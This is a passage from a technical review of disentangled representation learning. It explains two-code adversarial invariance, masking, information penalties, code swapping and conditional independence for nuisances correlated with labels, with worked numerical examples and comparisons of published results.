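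The argument also requires the nuisances to be independent of the label. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of 3s and 8s, and 90% of the 3s but only 10% of the 8s are red. If *e1* identifies the digit and *e2* records the colour, the codes share about 0.53 bits of information even though each holds what it should. The adversaries can therefore partly predict one code from the other, and the encoder can reduce this overlap only by damaging the intended separation. For instance, removing colour from *e2* would prevent this prediction, but the decoder would then have to get the colour from *e1*.

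Even when both assumptions hold, training may not reach the equilibrium. The analysis assumes networks of unlimited capacity and perfect disentanglement, and the 34% recovery of the angle from *e1* shows that training did not achieve perfect disentanglement.

### Why squared error does not guarantee independence

Squared error can miss information, as the digits tilted left and right showed, and it is the only test that the paired adversaries apply. For a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary A outputs the average value of *e2* among all images with the same *e1*. For each entry of *e2*, its error is

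Var(*e2*) − Var(E[*e2* | *e1*]),

where Var is the variance and E[*e2* | *e1*] is that average. When the average is the same for every *e1*, the second term is zero and the adversary can do no better than a constant estimate. Statisticians call this condition mean independence. It is weaker than independence, because the spread of *e2* may still depend on *e1* when its average does not.

A small invented example shows how a nuisance can get past both adversaries. Half the digits have thick strokes and half have thin ones, and one entry of each code behaves as follows:

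| Stroke | Entry of *e1* | Entry of *e2* |
|---|---|---|
| Thick | +1 or −1, equally often | 0 |
| Thin | 0 | +1 or −1, equally often |

If the entry of *e1* is 0, the entry of *e2* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best squared-error estimate is 0. If the entry of *e1* is +1 or −1, the entry of *e2* is always 0. Adversary A therefore does best by always outputting 0, and so does adversary B. Yet the two entries share one bit of information, and a classifier trained to predict stroke thickness from *e1* would always be right, since any value other than 0 means a thick stroke.

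This example shows only that the objective permits such a leak, not that training tends to produce one. But the weakness is well known from an older method, predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991 to make the entries of a single code independent of one another. A predictor estimates each entry from the others, and the encoder maximises the predictor's squared error. The paired adversaries apply the same idea to two blocks of entries. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reviews the method. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), which removes a labelled variable from a single code, credits the 1991 work with introducing the adversarial approach.

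Schmidhuber notes that his method's proof of independence covers only binary codes. The average of a binary entry is its probability of being 1, which also determines its spread. The proof does not apply to Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance, because its codes can take any value in a range. Even binary codes could share information through combinations of entries that neither adversary can detect by predicting one entry at a time.

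*Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (2019) proves a similar guarantee for an adversary that predicts a labelled bias from a single code. If the adversary is flexible enough and its predictions have no covariance with the bias, the code and the bias are mean independent. Mean independence is stronger than having no linear relationship but weaker than full independence.

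Recent work offers two ways to close the gap. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) adds small networks that learn to transform each entry so that another network can predict it as well as possible. In the stroke example, squaring the entry of *e1* gives 1 for thick strokes and 0 for thin ones, which adversary B could predict perfectly from *e2*. The software rescales every transformed entry to a variance of 1, because otherwise the added networks could make prediction trivial by outputting a constant. De Plaen and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum only when all entries are independent. They designed the method for the entries of one code, but the same transformation could probably strengthen the paired adversaries.

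The other approach replaces prediction with a comparison. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, also train a task code and a noise code without nuisance labels. Their adversary receives some pairs in which both codes come from the same image and others in which the noise codes have been shuffled among images. If the codes are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and no adversary can tell them apart. In the stroke example, pairs from the same image always contain exactly one zero, while half of the shuffled pairs contain two or none, so this adversary would detect the leak.

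Methods that compare true and shuffled pairs may be harder to train. De Plaen and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind as unstable and in need of careful tuning. Ning and colleagues use a version of the adversary's loss meant to steady training. In their tests on synthetic data, performance fell sharply when the adversary's weight rose above 1.

Ning and colleagues' design also shows why the decoder matters in the 2018 method. Their model has no decoder, so its noise code could satisfy the adversarial objective by containing random numbers unrelated to the input. To prevent this, they train the noise code and the task code to predict the label jointly. This makes the noise code a poor substitute for *e2*, which should hold no label information. Later layers of their model recover useful features from the noise code.

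On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the better of the two training procedures classified 28.0% of test images correctly after training on 100 images, compared with 23.3% for an ordinary network. With 1,000 training images, it classified 51.9% correctly, compared with 45.1% for the ordinary network and 54.2% for a competing method without an adversary. These experiments tested learning from few examples, not unseen nuisances, so they only indirectly support using the stronger adversary against new angles or lighting.

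An adversary may not be necessary. In *Discovery and Separation of Features*, Jaiswal and colleagues replaced the paired adversaries with direct penalties and explicitly limited how much information *e1* could hold about the image. One version measured the dependence between the codes with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, and another limited the information in both codes. In both versions, the accuracy of recovering the angle from *e1* fell to 20%, no better than guessing. The explicit limit on *e1* may explain much of this drop, since the 2018 method limits that code only indirectly, through the noise.

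### Removing labelled biasing factors as well

The 2019 extension, Unified Adversarial Invariance, handles factors that are correlated with the label but that the classifier should not use. Jaiswal and colleagues call these biasing factors and give gender and race as examples. The extension adds a third adversary, which predicts the labelled factor from *e1* as in the single-code method. With L_bias for its loss and δ for its weight, the objectives become:

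```
encoder, predictor, decoder:   minimise   α · L_label + β · L_image − γ · (L_A + L_B) − δ · L_bias
adversaries:                   minimise   L_A + L_B + L_bias
```

The engineer needs labels only for the biasing factors. The rest of the model still moves unlabelled nuisances to *e2*. Biasing factors can move there too, so the decoder still has access to them. Setting δ = 0 gives the 2018 method.

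For these factors, Jaiswal and colleagues describe a win-lose equilibrium, because the third adversary's objective conflicts directly with prediction. In the example of the red and black 3s and 8s, colour and digit go together in 90% of the training images, so a task code that is independent of colour can hold at most 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to identify the digit. A large weight δ therefore forces the encoder to discard information that helps on the training set, so δ needs careful tuning.

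Jaiswal and colleagues tested the extension on tables of personal data, not images. One test used records of 45,222 people to predict whether each person was above a financial threshold of $50,000. The biasing factor was age, split into two groups. The extension was right 84% of the time, and a classifier trained afterwards could recover the age group from *e1* only 67% of the time. A single-code adversarial method was right 83% of the time, but the later classifier recovered the age group 89% of the time.

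Jaiswal and colleagues describe the 67% accuracy as complete invariance because 67% of the people belonged to the larger age group, so always guessing that group would score the same. But when groups are unequal in size, as with the mostly upright digits, accuracy can be no better than always guessing the larger group even if some information about the group remains, so the result doesn't prove complete invariance.

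### Comparison with a single code

The two-code method needs less labelling than a single code with an adversary, but it gives the engineer less control over what the encoder removes.

| | Single code with an adversary | Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance | Unified Adversarial Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance labels needed | For every factor to be removed | None | For biasing factors only |
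| Where the nuisance information should go | Out of the code | Into *e2* | Into *e2* |
| Factors correlated with the label | Removed if labelled, at a cost in accuracy | Mostly kept in *e1* | Removed if labelled, at a cost in accuracy |
| What an engineer can examine afterwards | One code | Both codes and images redrawn from each | Both codes and images redrawn from each |

The lack of labels matters most when the variation has no obvious name. In one experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures of clothing in unusual styles. The generator's settings don't correspond to simple factors such as angle or brightness, so an adversary trained on labels would have had no clear target. On extreme generated styles, a plain classifier trained only on real pictures was 64.0% accurate. Adding generated pictures to its training set raised this to 87.6%. The two-code model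 trained on the same pictures reached 88.9%, so most of the improvement came from the extra pictures.

A second code could also help engineers find unexpected nuisances, because they can reconstruct images from it and look at what it contains. Testing a single code for leakage usually means choosing a nuisance and labelling it first. Jaiswal and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained a new decoder on each code separately. For face photographs, the images reconstructed from *e1* showed the person's identity with little trace of the lighting, and those from *e2* showed the lighting without the identity. Such images are sometimes hard to interpret. For handwritten digits, those from *e2* showed the rotation along with other variation that the researchers could not easily describe.

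Nuisance information in *e1* can also be too weak to show in a redrawn image. If *e1* holds only a little information about lighting, a decoder trained on squared error will draw something close to average lighting, and the image will look as if *e1* held none. It is safer to also train classifiers to predict the nuisance from *e1* and the label from *e2*. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for the accuracy of predicting the label from *e2*, since label information there would mean that the separation was incomplete.

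Peri and colleagues made a similar check on their voice recordings, where the speaker's identity was the label. They grouped the recordings by how similar their codes were and measured how well the groups matched the true speakers, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The task code *e1* scored 92% and the nuisance code *e2* scored 65%, so *e2* still contained a good deal of information about the speaker. This doesn't directly harm a classifier that uses only *e1*, but it would matter to a team that wanted to share or reuse *e2* assuming it no longer identified anyone.

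## Separating with masks, swaps and three-part codes

The 2018 two-code method left some information about the rotation angle in the task code. Researchers have since tried several ways to get a cleaner separation. Most of these need something extra, such as nuisance labels, specially chosen pairs of images or more computing time.

### Adversarial forgetting

Jaiswal and colleagues introduced adversarial forgetting in 2020. Its encoder records everything about the image in a full code *e*, and training does not push it to hide the nuisance. A separate network computes a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of *e*. Multiplying each entry by its mask value gives the task code *e1*, so a mask value of 0 deletes an entry and 1 leaves it unchanged.

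```
encoder:        image x   → full code e
mask network:   image x   → mask m
                m × e     → task code e1
decoder:        e         → redrawn image
predictor:      e1        → label y
adversary:      e1        → nuisance s
```

With weights ρ, δ and λ, the objectives are:

```
all networks except the adversary:
    minimise   L_label + ρ · L_image − δ · L_adv + λ · Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)
adversary:
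    minimise   L_adv
```

The software blocks the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so L_adv changes only the mask network. Otherwise, the encoder would receive conflicting gradients about the angle of a tilted 7, because the decoder needs the angle and the adversary's loss penalises it. The published formula has a plus sign before L_adv, which can mislead readers, as in the 2018 paper.

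The last term pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. The product *m*(1 − *m*) peaks at 0.25 when *m* = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 − 2*m*, so minimising it lowers values below one half and raises values above it. Jaiswal and colleagues found that this term improved results in all their experiments.

A mask can only weaken or pass a whole entry, so it can't separate the angle from the digit's shape if one entry mixes the two. But the predictor's gradient reaches the encoder, so training pushes the encoder to put label information into entries that the mask passes.

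Because the full code stays intact, one encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own mask. Jaiswal and colleagues tested this on simple drawn shapes, using one mask to predict shape without position and another to predict size without orientation. Accuracy on both tasks was 99%, the same as for an ordinary network. Accuracy in recovering position fell from 94% to 50%, and accuracy in recovering orientation fell from 40% to 25%. The researchers give these lower figures as chance level.

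On the rotated digits, a probe (a new classifier trained afterwards to measure leftover nuisance information) also predicted the angle from the task code no better than chance. But unlike the 2018 method, this one needs a nuisance label for every training image.

### How much information a mask lets through

Jaiswal and colleagues support the design with a bound on the information that passes through the mask. For one entry with a fixed mask value *m*, they write the masked entry as *e1* = *m* · *e* + ε, where ε is a small amount of random noise with a bell-curve distribution. The information that *e1* holds about *e* is the entropy of *e1* minus the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so

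*I(e1; e)* ≤ ½ log₂(1 + *m*² · Var(*e*) / Var(ε)).

Suppose the entry has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01. With *m* = 1, the bound is ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify one of ten digits. With *m* = 0.1, it is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The masked entry cannot hold more information about the angle than it holds about *e*, so a small mask value also limits leakage.

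Intermediate mask values offer much less protection. At *m* = 0.5, the bound is about 2.35 bits, slightly more than the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five equally likely angles. This is a good reason to push the mask towards 0 or 1.

The argument depends on the noise. Without noise, and in exact arithmetic, multiplying an entry by 0.1 loses no information, because the next layer can multiply it by 10. As the noise variance shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit for every mask value except 0.

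Jaiswal and colleagues add no noise in practice, arguing that rounding and clipping in the computer have the same effect. This is doubtful for moderate mask values, because floating-point numbers keep about as many significant digits for 0.01234567 as for 0.1234567. The bound therefore guarantees little about a trained network unless the unwanted entries have mask values very close to zero or the team adds noise deliberately.

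The mask can also carry information, because the mask network computes it from the image. Suppose an entry of *e* is always 1, and its mask value is 1 for tilted digits and 0 for upright ones. The masked entry then reveals whether a digit is tilted, even though the original entry does not. The adversary can detect this leak because it receives the masked code *e1*, which is a reason to test that code and not just inspect the mask.

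### Measured noise instead of an adversary

A related design by Jaiswal and colleagues, *Discovery and Separation of Features* (2019), does add noise, and in a form that lets the software calculate how much information gets through. It has two codes but no adversary, and training maximises

α *I(e1; y)* + *I(x; e1, e2)* − λ *I(e1; x)* − γ *I(e1; e2)*.

The third term, the direct limit on the task code, is the main change from the 2018 method.

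To calculate this term, the encoder produces a value *f(x)* and a noise scale *S(x)* for each entry, and the entry becomes *f(x)* + *S(x)* · ε. The software builds the noise ε from the codes of other training images, so that ε has the same distribution as the entry itself. Their entropies then cancel, leaving

*I(e1; x)* = −E[log₂ *S(x)*],

where E is the average over images. A noise scale of ½ lets through 1 bit and a scale of ⅛ lets through 3 bits. The formula is exact for an endless sum of noise terms, which the implementation cuts off at the size of the training batch.

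One version of the method also obtains independence by compression. The identity for the overlap between two codes turns the objective into

α *I(e1; y)* + (1 + γ) *I(x; e1, e2)* − (λ + γ) *I(e1; x)* − γ *I(e2; x)*.

Both codes must be small, especially the task code, but together they must still describe the image. The other version keeps the original objective and measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which tests whether image pairs with similar task codes also tend to have similar nuisance codes.

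Jaiswal and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, chairs and faces. On the faces, a probe recovered the lighting from the task code of the 2018 method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using a single code with the information limit reduced recovery to 25%. That code identified the person 83% of the time, and adding a nuisance code with the dependence statistic raised this to 87%. In this experiment, the information limit removed the lighting information, and the nuisance code helped keep useful information that compression would otherwise have discarded.

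### Swapping parts of the code between images

Independence between codes doesn't guarantee that each code holds the intended factors. Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, adapt an earlier proof of this. Suppose entry *a* records slant, entry *b* records colour, and the two are independent with the same bell-curve distribution centred on zero. The entries (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and have that same distribution, so no test of independence can distinguish them from *a* and *b*, even though each mixes slant with colour.

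Zhu and colleagues also apply the proof to separating label from nuisance information. The proof is less convincing there, because a task code that blends the two in this way usually predicts the label worse, which the label loss penalises. But a separate entry for the angle could remain in the task code without harming prediction.

Their solution uses pairs of images as extra supervision. It divides the code into three parts, one for the task, one for known nuisances and one for unknown nuisances. Known nuisances are the factors that a team can vary deliberately when it chooses pairs. The supervision gives only *k*, the number of factors that differ between the two images, and not which factors differ or what their values are.

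The encoder gives each entry a mean and a spread instead of a single number. For each nuisance entry, the software scores how much the two images' distributions differ. If both have the same spread σ, the score is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. The software leaves the *k* entries with the highest scores in place and swaps the others between the images. The decoder then redraws both images, and a loss penalises any change from the decoder's images before the swap.

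In this invented example, two pictures show green 7s on different backgrounds, so *k* = 1. Every entry has a spread of 0.5.

| Nuisance entry | Mean, image 1 | Mean, image 2 | Score | Image 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | −0.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 (kept) |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.02 | −0.4 |

If only the first entry affects the background colour, the swap hardly changes the redrawn picture. If the second entry also affects it, the swap shifts the background colour and the loss rises. Training therefore concentrates the background colour in one entry.

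Swapping many entries early in training causes mistakes because the scores are still unreliable. Zhu and colleagues therefore start by swapping one entry and gradually increase the number. They also begin with pairs that differ in a single factor. On rendered 3D shapes, these two changes raised one metric of how cleanly each factor occupies its own entry from 0.49 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1.

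### Averaging the task code within a class

The swaps organise the known nuisances, but an unknown nuisance such as rotation could remain in the task code. To move it out, Zhu and colleagues average the means and variances of the task codes across all same-label images in a training batch. The decoder redraws each image from this class average and the image's own nuisance code, and the result should match the original reconstruction.

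If the task code holds the angle of a tilted 7, averaging that code over many 7s blurs the angle, and the redrawn digit comes out wrong. The encoder can correct this by putting the angle in the nuisance code. These reconstruction checks replace the adversary.

There is a loophole, though. If both codes contain the angle, the decoder can take it from the nuisance code and ignore the copy in the task code, so the check doesn't remove that copy. A contrastive loss helps here by pulling together the task codes of images with the same label and pushing apart those with different labels. For an image *i* and another image *j* of the same class, it is

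−log [ exp(*eᵢ* · *eⱼ* / τ) / Σₐ exp(*eᵢ* · *eₐ* / τ) ],

where *eᵢ* is the task code of image *i*, the dot product measures similarity, the sum covers the other images in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the batch contains an upright 7, a tilted 7 and a 1. If the two 7s have a similarity of 0.9 and the upright 7 has a similarity of 0.1 to the 1, the loss for the upright 7 is about 0.18. If recording the tilt lowers the similarity between the 7s to 0.5, the loss doubles to about 0.37. This loss therefore directly penalizes recording the tilt in the task code, which the label loss alone does not do.

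The contrastive loss worked well only when Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier separately from the rest of the model. On coloured digits rotated by 65 degrees, worst-case accuracy (the accuracy on the nuisance group where the classifier does worst) was 68% with joint training and 82% with separate training.

The reconstructions suggest that the separation worked on coloured digits. When the researchers replaced the task code with random numbers, the decoder drew unrecognisable digits in the right colours. When they replaced the nuisance code instead, the digits kept their shape and changed colour.

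Zhu and colleagues tested the method on digits, rendered shapes and images of real objects. Two images that differ in exactly two factors are easy to find in such datasets because the factors are recorded. For ordinary photographs, researchers would have to stage the pairs or create them by altering images. The model never receives the nuisance labels, but researchers may still need them to choose the pairs.

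### Critics that compare pairs of codes

Pairs of images can also make a decoder unnecessary. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation* (Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner, 2019) uses pairs with something in common, such as the same digit in two colours. A critic, a network that scores how well two items belong together, learns to match each image with the shared code of the other image in its pair. Recording colour in the shared code doesn't help with this matching, because the colours of the two images are unrelated.

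This exchange was essential. When Sanchez and colleagues instead matched each image with its own shared code, a probe could recover the background colour almost every time. With the exchange, the probe was right 8.2% of the time, no better than guessing among 12 colours.

In a second stage, they freeze the shared code and train another encoder to capture the rest of the image. To limit how much the second code repeats the first, they use an adversary that compares true and shuffled pairs of codes, like the one Ning and colleagues use. On coloured digits, one pass through the training data took 20 minutes, compared with 115 minutes for an earlier method that generated images.

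The method also worked on rendered shapes and satellite photographs, but separation was weaker on handwriting. Each handwriting pair was two words by the same writer, so only the shared code should have contained information about the writer. A probe still recovered the writer from the second code 11% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among 50 writers.

Sanchez and colleagues used the shuffled-pair adversary because training failed to converge when they tried to minimise a direct estimate of mutual information. One such estimate relies on the inequality

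*I(e1; e2)* ≥ E_true[*T*] − log E_shuffled[exp(*T*)],

where *T* is the critic's score for a pair of codes and the averages cover true and shuffled pairs. In the earlier stroke-thickness example, a critic can give a score of log 2 to pairs with exactly one zero and a very low score to all others. This brings the right-hand side to log 2, or one bit, which is all the information that the codes share.

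The estimate is a lower bound, so a poorly trained critic makes the codes look more independent than they are. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) got this kind of critic to work by updating it many extra times for each encoder update, which multiplied the amount of training. Their second code learned to predict a labelled nuisance. In one test, the label was a lung condition and the nuisance was the patient's sex, and the two matched in 95% of the training images.

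On test images without this correlation, a probe recovered the patient's sex from the task code 85% of the time with no penalty, 69% with gradient reversal on a single code and 52% with the critic, which required extra training. Guessing would give 50%.

Müller and Berens also tried a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how much two distributions differ. They applied it to the distributions of *e1* and *e2*. Used this way, the statistic doesn't test independence, because two identical codes have identical distributions and would receive no penalty. On digits, a probe recovered stroke thickness from the task code 72% of the time with this penalty and 80% without it.

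### Labels on both sides

The adversaries can also predict labels instead of codes. *DualDis* (Robert, Thome and Cord, 2019) trains one code to predict the class and another to predict labelled attributes, such as the direction of the light. One adversary tries to predict the attributes from the class code, and another tries to predict the class from the attribute code. A decoder redraws the image from both codes.

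Robert and colleagues compared DualDis with their own version of the 2018 adversarial loss on three image datasets, two of faces and one of toys. On the smaller face dataset, with 38 people, a classifier could identify the person from the nuisance code 72% of the time with the 2018 loss and 1% with DualDis. The light direction could be recovered from the task code 52% of the time with the 2018 loss and 27% with DualDis. Only DualDis used attribute labels in training, so the comparison reflects the value of the labels as much as that of the design.

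Labelling the attributes of only a fraction of the images may be enough. On the larger face dataset, Robert and colleagues averaged accuracy and separation into one score out of 100. DualDis scored 68.0 with all attribute labels and 66.8 with 4% of them, while the best competing method scored 65.2.

The decoder can also generate training images for combinations of person and lighting that are missing from the original photographs. With 240 original face photographs, adding 60 generated images per person raised identification accuracy from 48.9% to 58.6%. With 480 originals, the gain was smaller, from 78.9% to 82.8%.

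### Designs from 2026

Strict separation can remove too much. If a faint feature of the object resembles noise, the encoder may move it to the nuisance code to satisfy the adversary. Ning and colleagues address this in Adversarial Information Separation by passing the first noise code to a second pair of encoders, which extract another task code from it. The final predictor uses both task codes. By the chain rule for mutual information,

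*I(e1, e1′; y)* = *I(e1; y)* + *I(e1′; y | e1)*,

where *e1′* is the second task code. The last term is the label information that the first task code missed.

Removing this second stage hurt performance more than removing the adversary did. The first task code also had to be small. In tests on synthetic data, four entries worked best. With eight, the first stage captured nearly everything and left little for the second to recover. CIFAR-10 was the only image dataset in the experiments, which otherwise used tabular data such as concrete recipes. Because the second stage selects whatever helps predict the training labels, it could also bring back a nuisance correlated with them.

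*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) introduces DisCoVR, which learns a shared code and a code specific to a labelled condition, such as whether a person wears glasses. One decoder redraws the image from the shared code alone, and another uses both codes. The adversary tries to predict the condition from the first decoder's image instead of from the shared code.

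The first decoder prevents the shared code from becoming empty. Slavutsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits and face photographs. In the face test, the shared code produced faint "pseudo-glasses" on every face, whether or not the person wore glasses, as it should if the decoder has no information about the condition.

They found that using the redrawn image often made training steadier. But the redrawn image is a weaker test of leakage, because the shared code may contain information about glasses that the decoder doesn't draw. A team that trains a classifier on the shared code should therefore probe the code directly.

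### Requirements and costs

The "extra labels" column lists what each design needs in addition to class labels. DisCoVR doesn't use class labels, so a team would need them only to train a classifier on its shared code.

| Design | Extra labels | What the adversary sees | What the decoder redraws the image from | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial forgetting | A nuisance label for every image | The masked task code | The full code before masking | A mask network, a decoder and ten adversary updates per update of the other networks |
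| Discovery and Separation of Features | None | No adversary | Both codes | A decoder and calculations of information or dependence |
| Three-part codes | Image pairs with a known number of differences | No adversary | All three parts, before and after swapping or averaging | Several reconstructions per image |
| Shared and exclusive codes with critics | None if pairs share a class label | True and shuffled pairs of codes | No reconstruction | Two training stages and several critics |
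| DualDis | Attribute labels for at least some images | Each code separately | Both codes | A decoder and two adversaries |
| Adversarial Information Separation | None | True and shuffled pairs of codes | No reconstruction | A second separation stage and two adversary updates per step |
| DisCoVR | A condition label for every image | The image redrawn from the shared code | The shared code alone, and both codes | Two decoders and an adversary |

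## Handling nuisances that are correlated with the label

Most of the penalties described so far aim for full independence, either between the task code and the nuisance or between the two codes. This is the wrong target when the nuisance is correlated with the label in the training images. The earlier example had equal numbers of 3s and 8s, with 90% of the 3s and 10% of the 8s coloured red. A task code that identifies the digit there also reveals the likely colour, even if the encoder ignores colour.

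The resulting errors occur on new or rare combinations of familiar values, such as black 3s. Values outside the training range, such as a steeper tilt, are a separate problem.

### Why full independence loses information

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, put the difficulty into a proposition. They train the task code *e1* to predict the label *y* and the nuisance code *e2* to predict the nuisance *s*, using labels for both. If *I(y; s) > 0*, then enforcing *I(e1; e2) = 0* leaves at least one code incomplete:

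*I(e1; y) < H(y)* or *I(e2; s) < H(s)*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that both codes are complete, so *e1* determines the label and *e2* determines the nuisance. Computing something from a code cannot add information, so the codes must share at least as much information as the label and the nuisance do. That gives *I(e1; e2) ≥ I(y; s) > 0*, which contradicts the requirement that the codes share nothing. (Funke and colleagues reach the contradiction by a longer route, through identities for the information shared among three and four variables.)

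A similar argument shows how much information goes missing:

*H(y | e1) + H(s | e2) ≥ I(y; s) − I(e1; e2)*.

In the example, the digit and the colour each carry 1 bit of information, and they share 0.53 bits. Fully independent codes for the two must therefore lose at least 0.53 of the 2 bits in total.

### Independence within each group

Funke and colleagues replace full independence with two weaker conditions:

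*I(e1; e2 | y) = 0* and *I(e1; e2 | s) = 0*.

The first quantity is the information the codes share among images with the same label, averaged over the labels. The second is computed the same way for images with the same nuisance value. For example, among images of the digit 3, a code that records only the digit is constant, so it cannot help predict the colour. The table gives the shared information, in bits, for four ways of storing digit and colour.

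| *e1* records | *e2* records | Shared overall | Shared given the digit | Shared given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit and colour | Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Digit | Digit and colour | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Nothing | Colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalising the overall dependence between the task and nuisance codes favours an empty task code over the correct separation. The conditional penalties are zero in both cases, so the label loss can favour the correct separation. Conditioning on the digit detects colour in the task code, which is the leak that harms the classifier, and conditioning on the colour detects the digit in the nuisance code.

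### A regression with two numbers

Funke and colleagues compare the three options on a problem small enough to solve exactly. In our notation, *y* and *s* each have variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.8. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, *x1* = *y* + noise and *x2* = *s* + noise, and must estimate both. All the distributions are Gaussian. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results follow from a variance of 0.1. The problem is symmetric, so we only need to work out the estimate of *y*.

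Without a penalty, the best estimate uses both measurements, because *x2* helps to correct the noise in *x1*. The sum (*y* + *s*)/√2 has variance 1.8 and the difference (*y* − *s*)/√2 has variance 0.2. Least squares shrinks the measured sum by 1.8/1.9 = 0.947 and the measured difference by 0.2/0.3 = 0.667. Half the total of these factors is the weight on *x1*, and half their difference is the weight on *x2*:

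*ŷ* = 0.807 *x1* + 0.140 *x2*.

If the correlation in use is *r*, the average squared error is

(1 − 0.807)² + 0.140² − 2(1 − 0.807)(0.140)*r* + 0.1(0.807² + 0.140²).

The estimate's mean squared error is 0.081 in training, where *r* = 0.8, and 0.124 when *r* = 0. Since *y* has variance 1, the estimate explains 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% once the correlation disappears.

For full independence, the two codes must be uncorrelated, which is the same as independent for bell curves. The best estimate under this constraint is

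*ŷ* = 1.066 *x1* − 0.460 *x2*.

The negative weight subtracts much of what *y* and *s* share, including real information about *y*. The estimate explains only 69.8% of the variance in training and 65.0% at zero correlation.

For conditional independence, let *e1* = *a x1* + *b x2* and *e2* = *c x1* + *d x2*. Once *y* is known, *x1* varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, while *x2* still has variance 1 − 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.46. Once *s* is known, the two variances change places. The conditions are therefore

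0.1 *ac* + 0.46 *bd* = 0 and 0.46 *ac* + 0.1 *bd* = 0,

and both hold only if *ac* and *bd* are zero. If neither code is empty, one of them must use only *x1* and the other only *x2*. The best estimate of *y* is then *x1*/1.1, where the division allows for the noise. (The paper prints the estimate as *x1* itself, which would explain 90.0% instead of the reported 90.9%.)

| Penalty | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 (training) | At correlation 0 | At correlation −0.8 |
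|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Full independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The last column shows the same error calculation for a reversed correlation. With conditional independence, the result is one point worse in training but 3.3 points better when the correlation disappears.

The gain from the penalty depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, the unpenalised estimate would explain 99.0% in training and 98.9% at zero correlation, so the penalty could improve it very little. When Funke and colleagues varied both settings, the unpenalised model's performance fell most under strong correlation and intermediate noise. A team whose images show the object clearly may therefore gain little from the penalty, even if the nuisance is strongly correlated with the label.

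### Shuffling codes within a group

A deep network has no such exact solution, so Funke and colleagues enforce the conditions with an adversary that compares real and shuffled pairs of codes. Unlike the shuffled-pair adversaries described earlier, it shuffles only among images that share an attribute value. One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a code for each image in a batch and splits it into *e1* and *e2*. One linear classifier predicts the label from *e1*, and another predicts the nuisance from *e2*.
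2. The software picks one value of one attribute, such as the digit 3, and selects the images that have it.
3. It keeps the codes of each selected image together as a real pair. It also makes shuffled pairs, each with *e1* from one selected image and *e2* from another.
4. The adversary receives a pair, along with the chosen attribute value, and predicts whether the pair is real or shuffled.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other digits and then for each colour.
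6. The adversary's parameters change to improve its predictions. The encoder's parameters change to make those predictions fail while keeping both classifiers accurate.

The red and black digits show why the selection matters. Suppose the codes are ideal, with only the digit in *e1* and only the colour in *e2*. If the software shuffled the whole batch, digit and colour would match the usual pattern in 90% of real pairs but only 50% of shuffled ones. An adversary could then tell real pairs from shuffled ones 70% of the time, and the encoder could prevent this only by damaging a code. If the software shuffles only among the 3s, real and shuffled pairs look the same, and the adversary can do no better than guess.

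If *e1* also records the colour, the colours in the two codes always match in real pairs but differ in 18% of shuffled pairs of 3s. The adversary can therefore correctly tell real pairs from shuffled ones 59% of the time, which gives the encoder a gradient to remove colour from *e1*.

This signal weakens as the correlation grows. If 99% of the 3s are red, only 2% of the shuffled pairs disagree, and the adversary's best accuracy is 51%. If every 3 is red, the signal disappears. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) states that, in general, every label must occur with every nuisance value, however rarely. Otherwise the images alone do not show which of the two properties should determine the label.

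The variety of these counterexamples matters as well as their number. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, 2021) trained classifiers on digits whose colour usually matched their class. When 5% of the training set broke the pattern and these images made up 1% of each batch, accuracy on digits without the correlation was 78.0%. It was 67.2% when only 1% of the training set broke the pattern but the researchers repeated those images to fill half of each batch. Collecting more black 3s is therefore likely to help more than repeating the same few.

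Lee and colleagues also shuffle codes, but they do so across the whole batch and to create extra counterexamples. They combine the task code of one image with the nuisance code of another and train the classifier on the mixed codes. Their method needs no nuisance labels because it assumes that the network learns the nuisance more easily than the label.

### Occluded digits and faces

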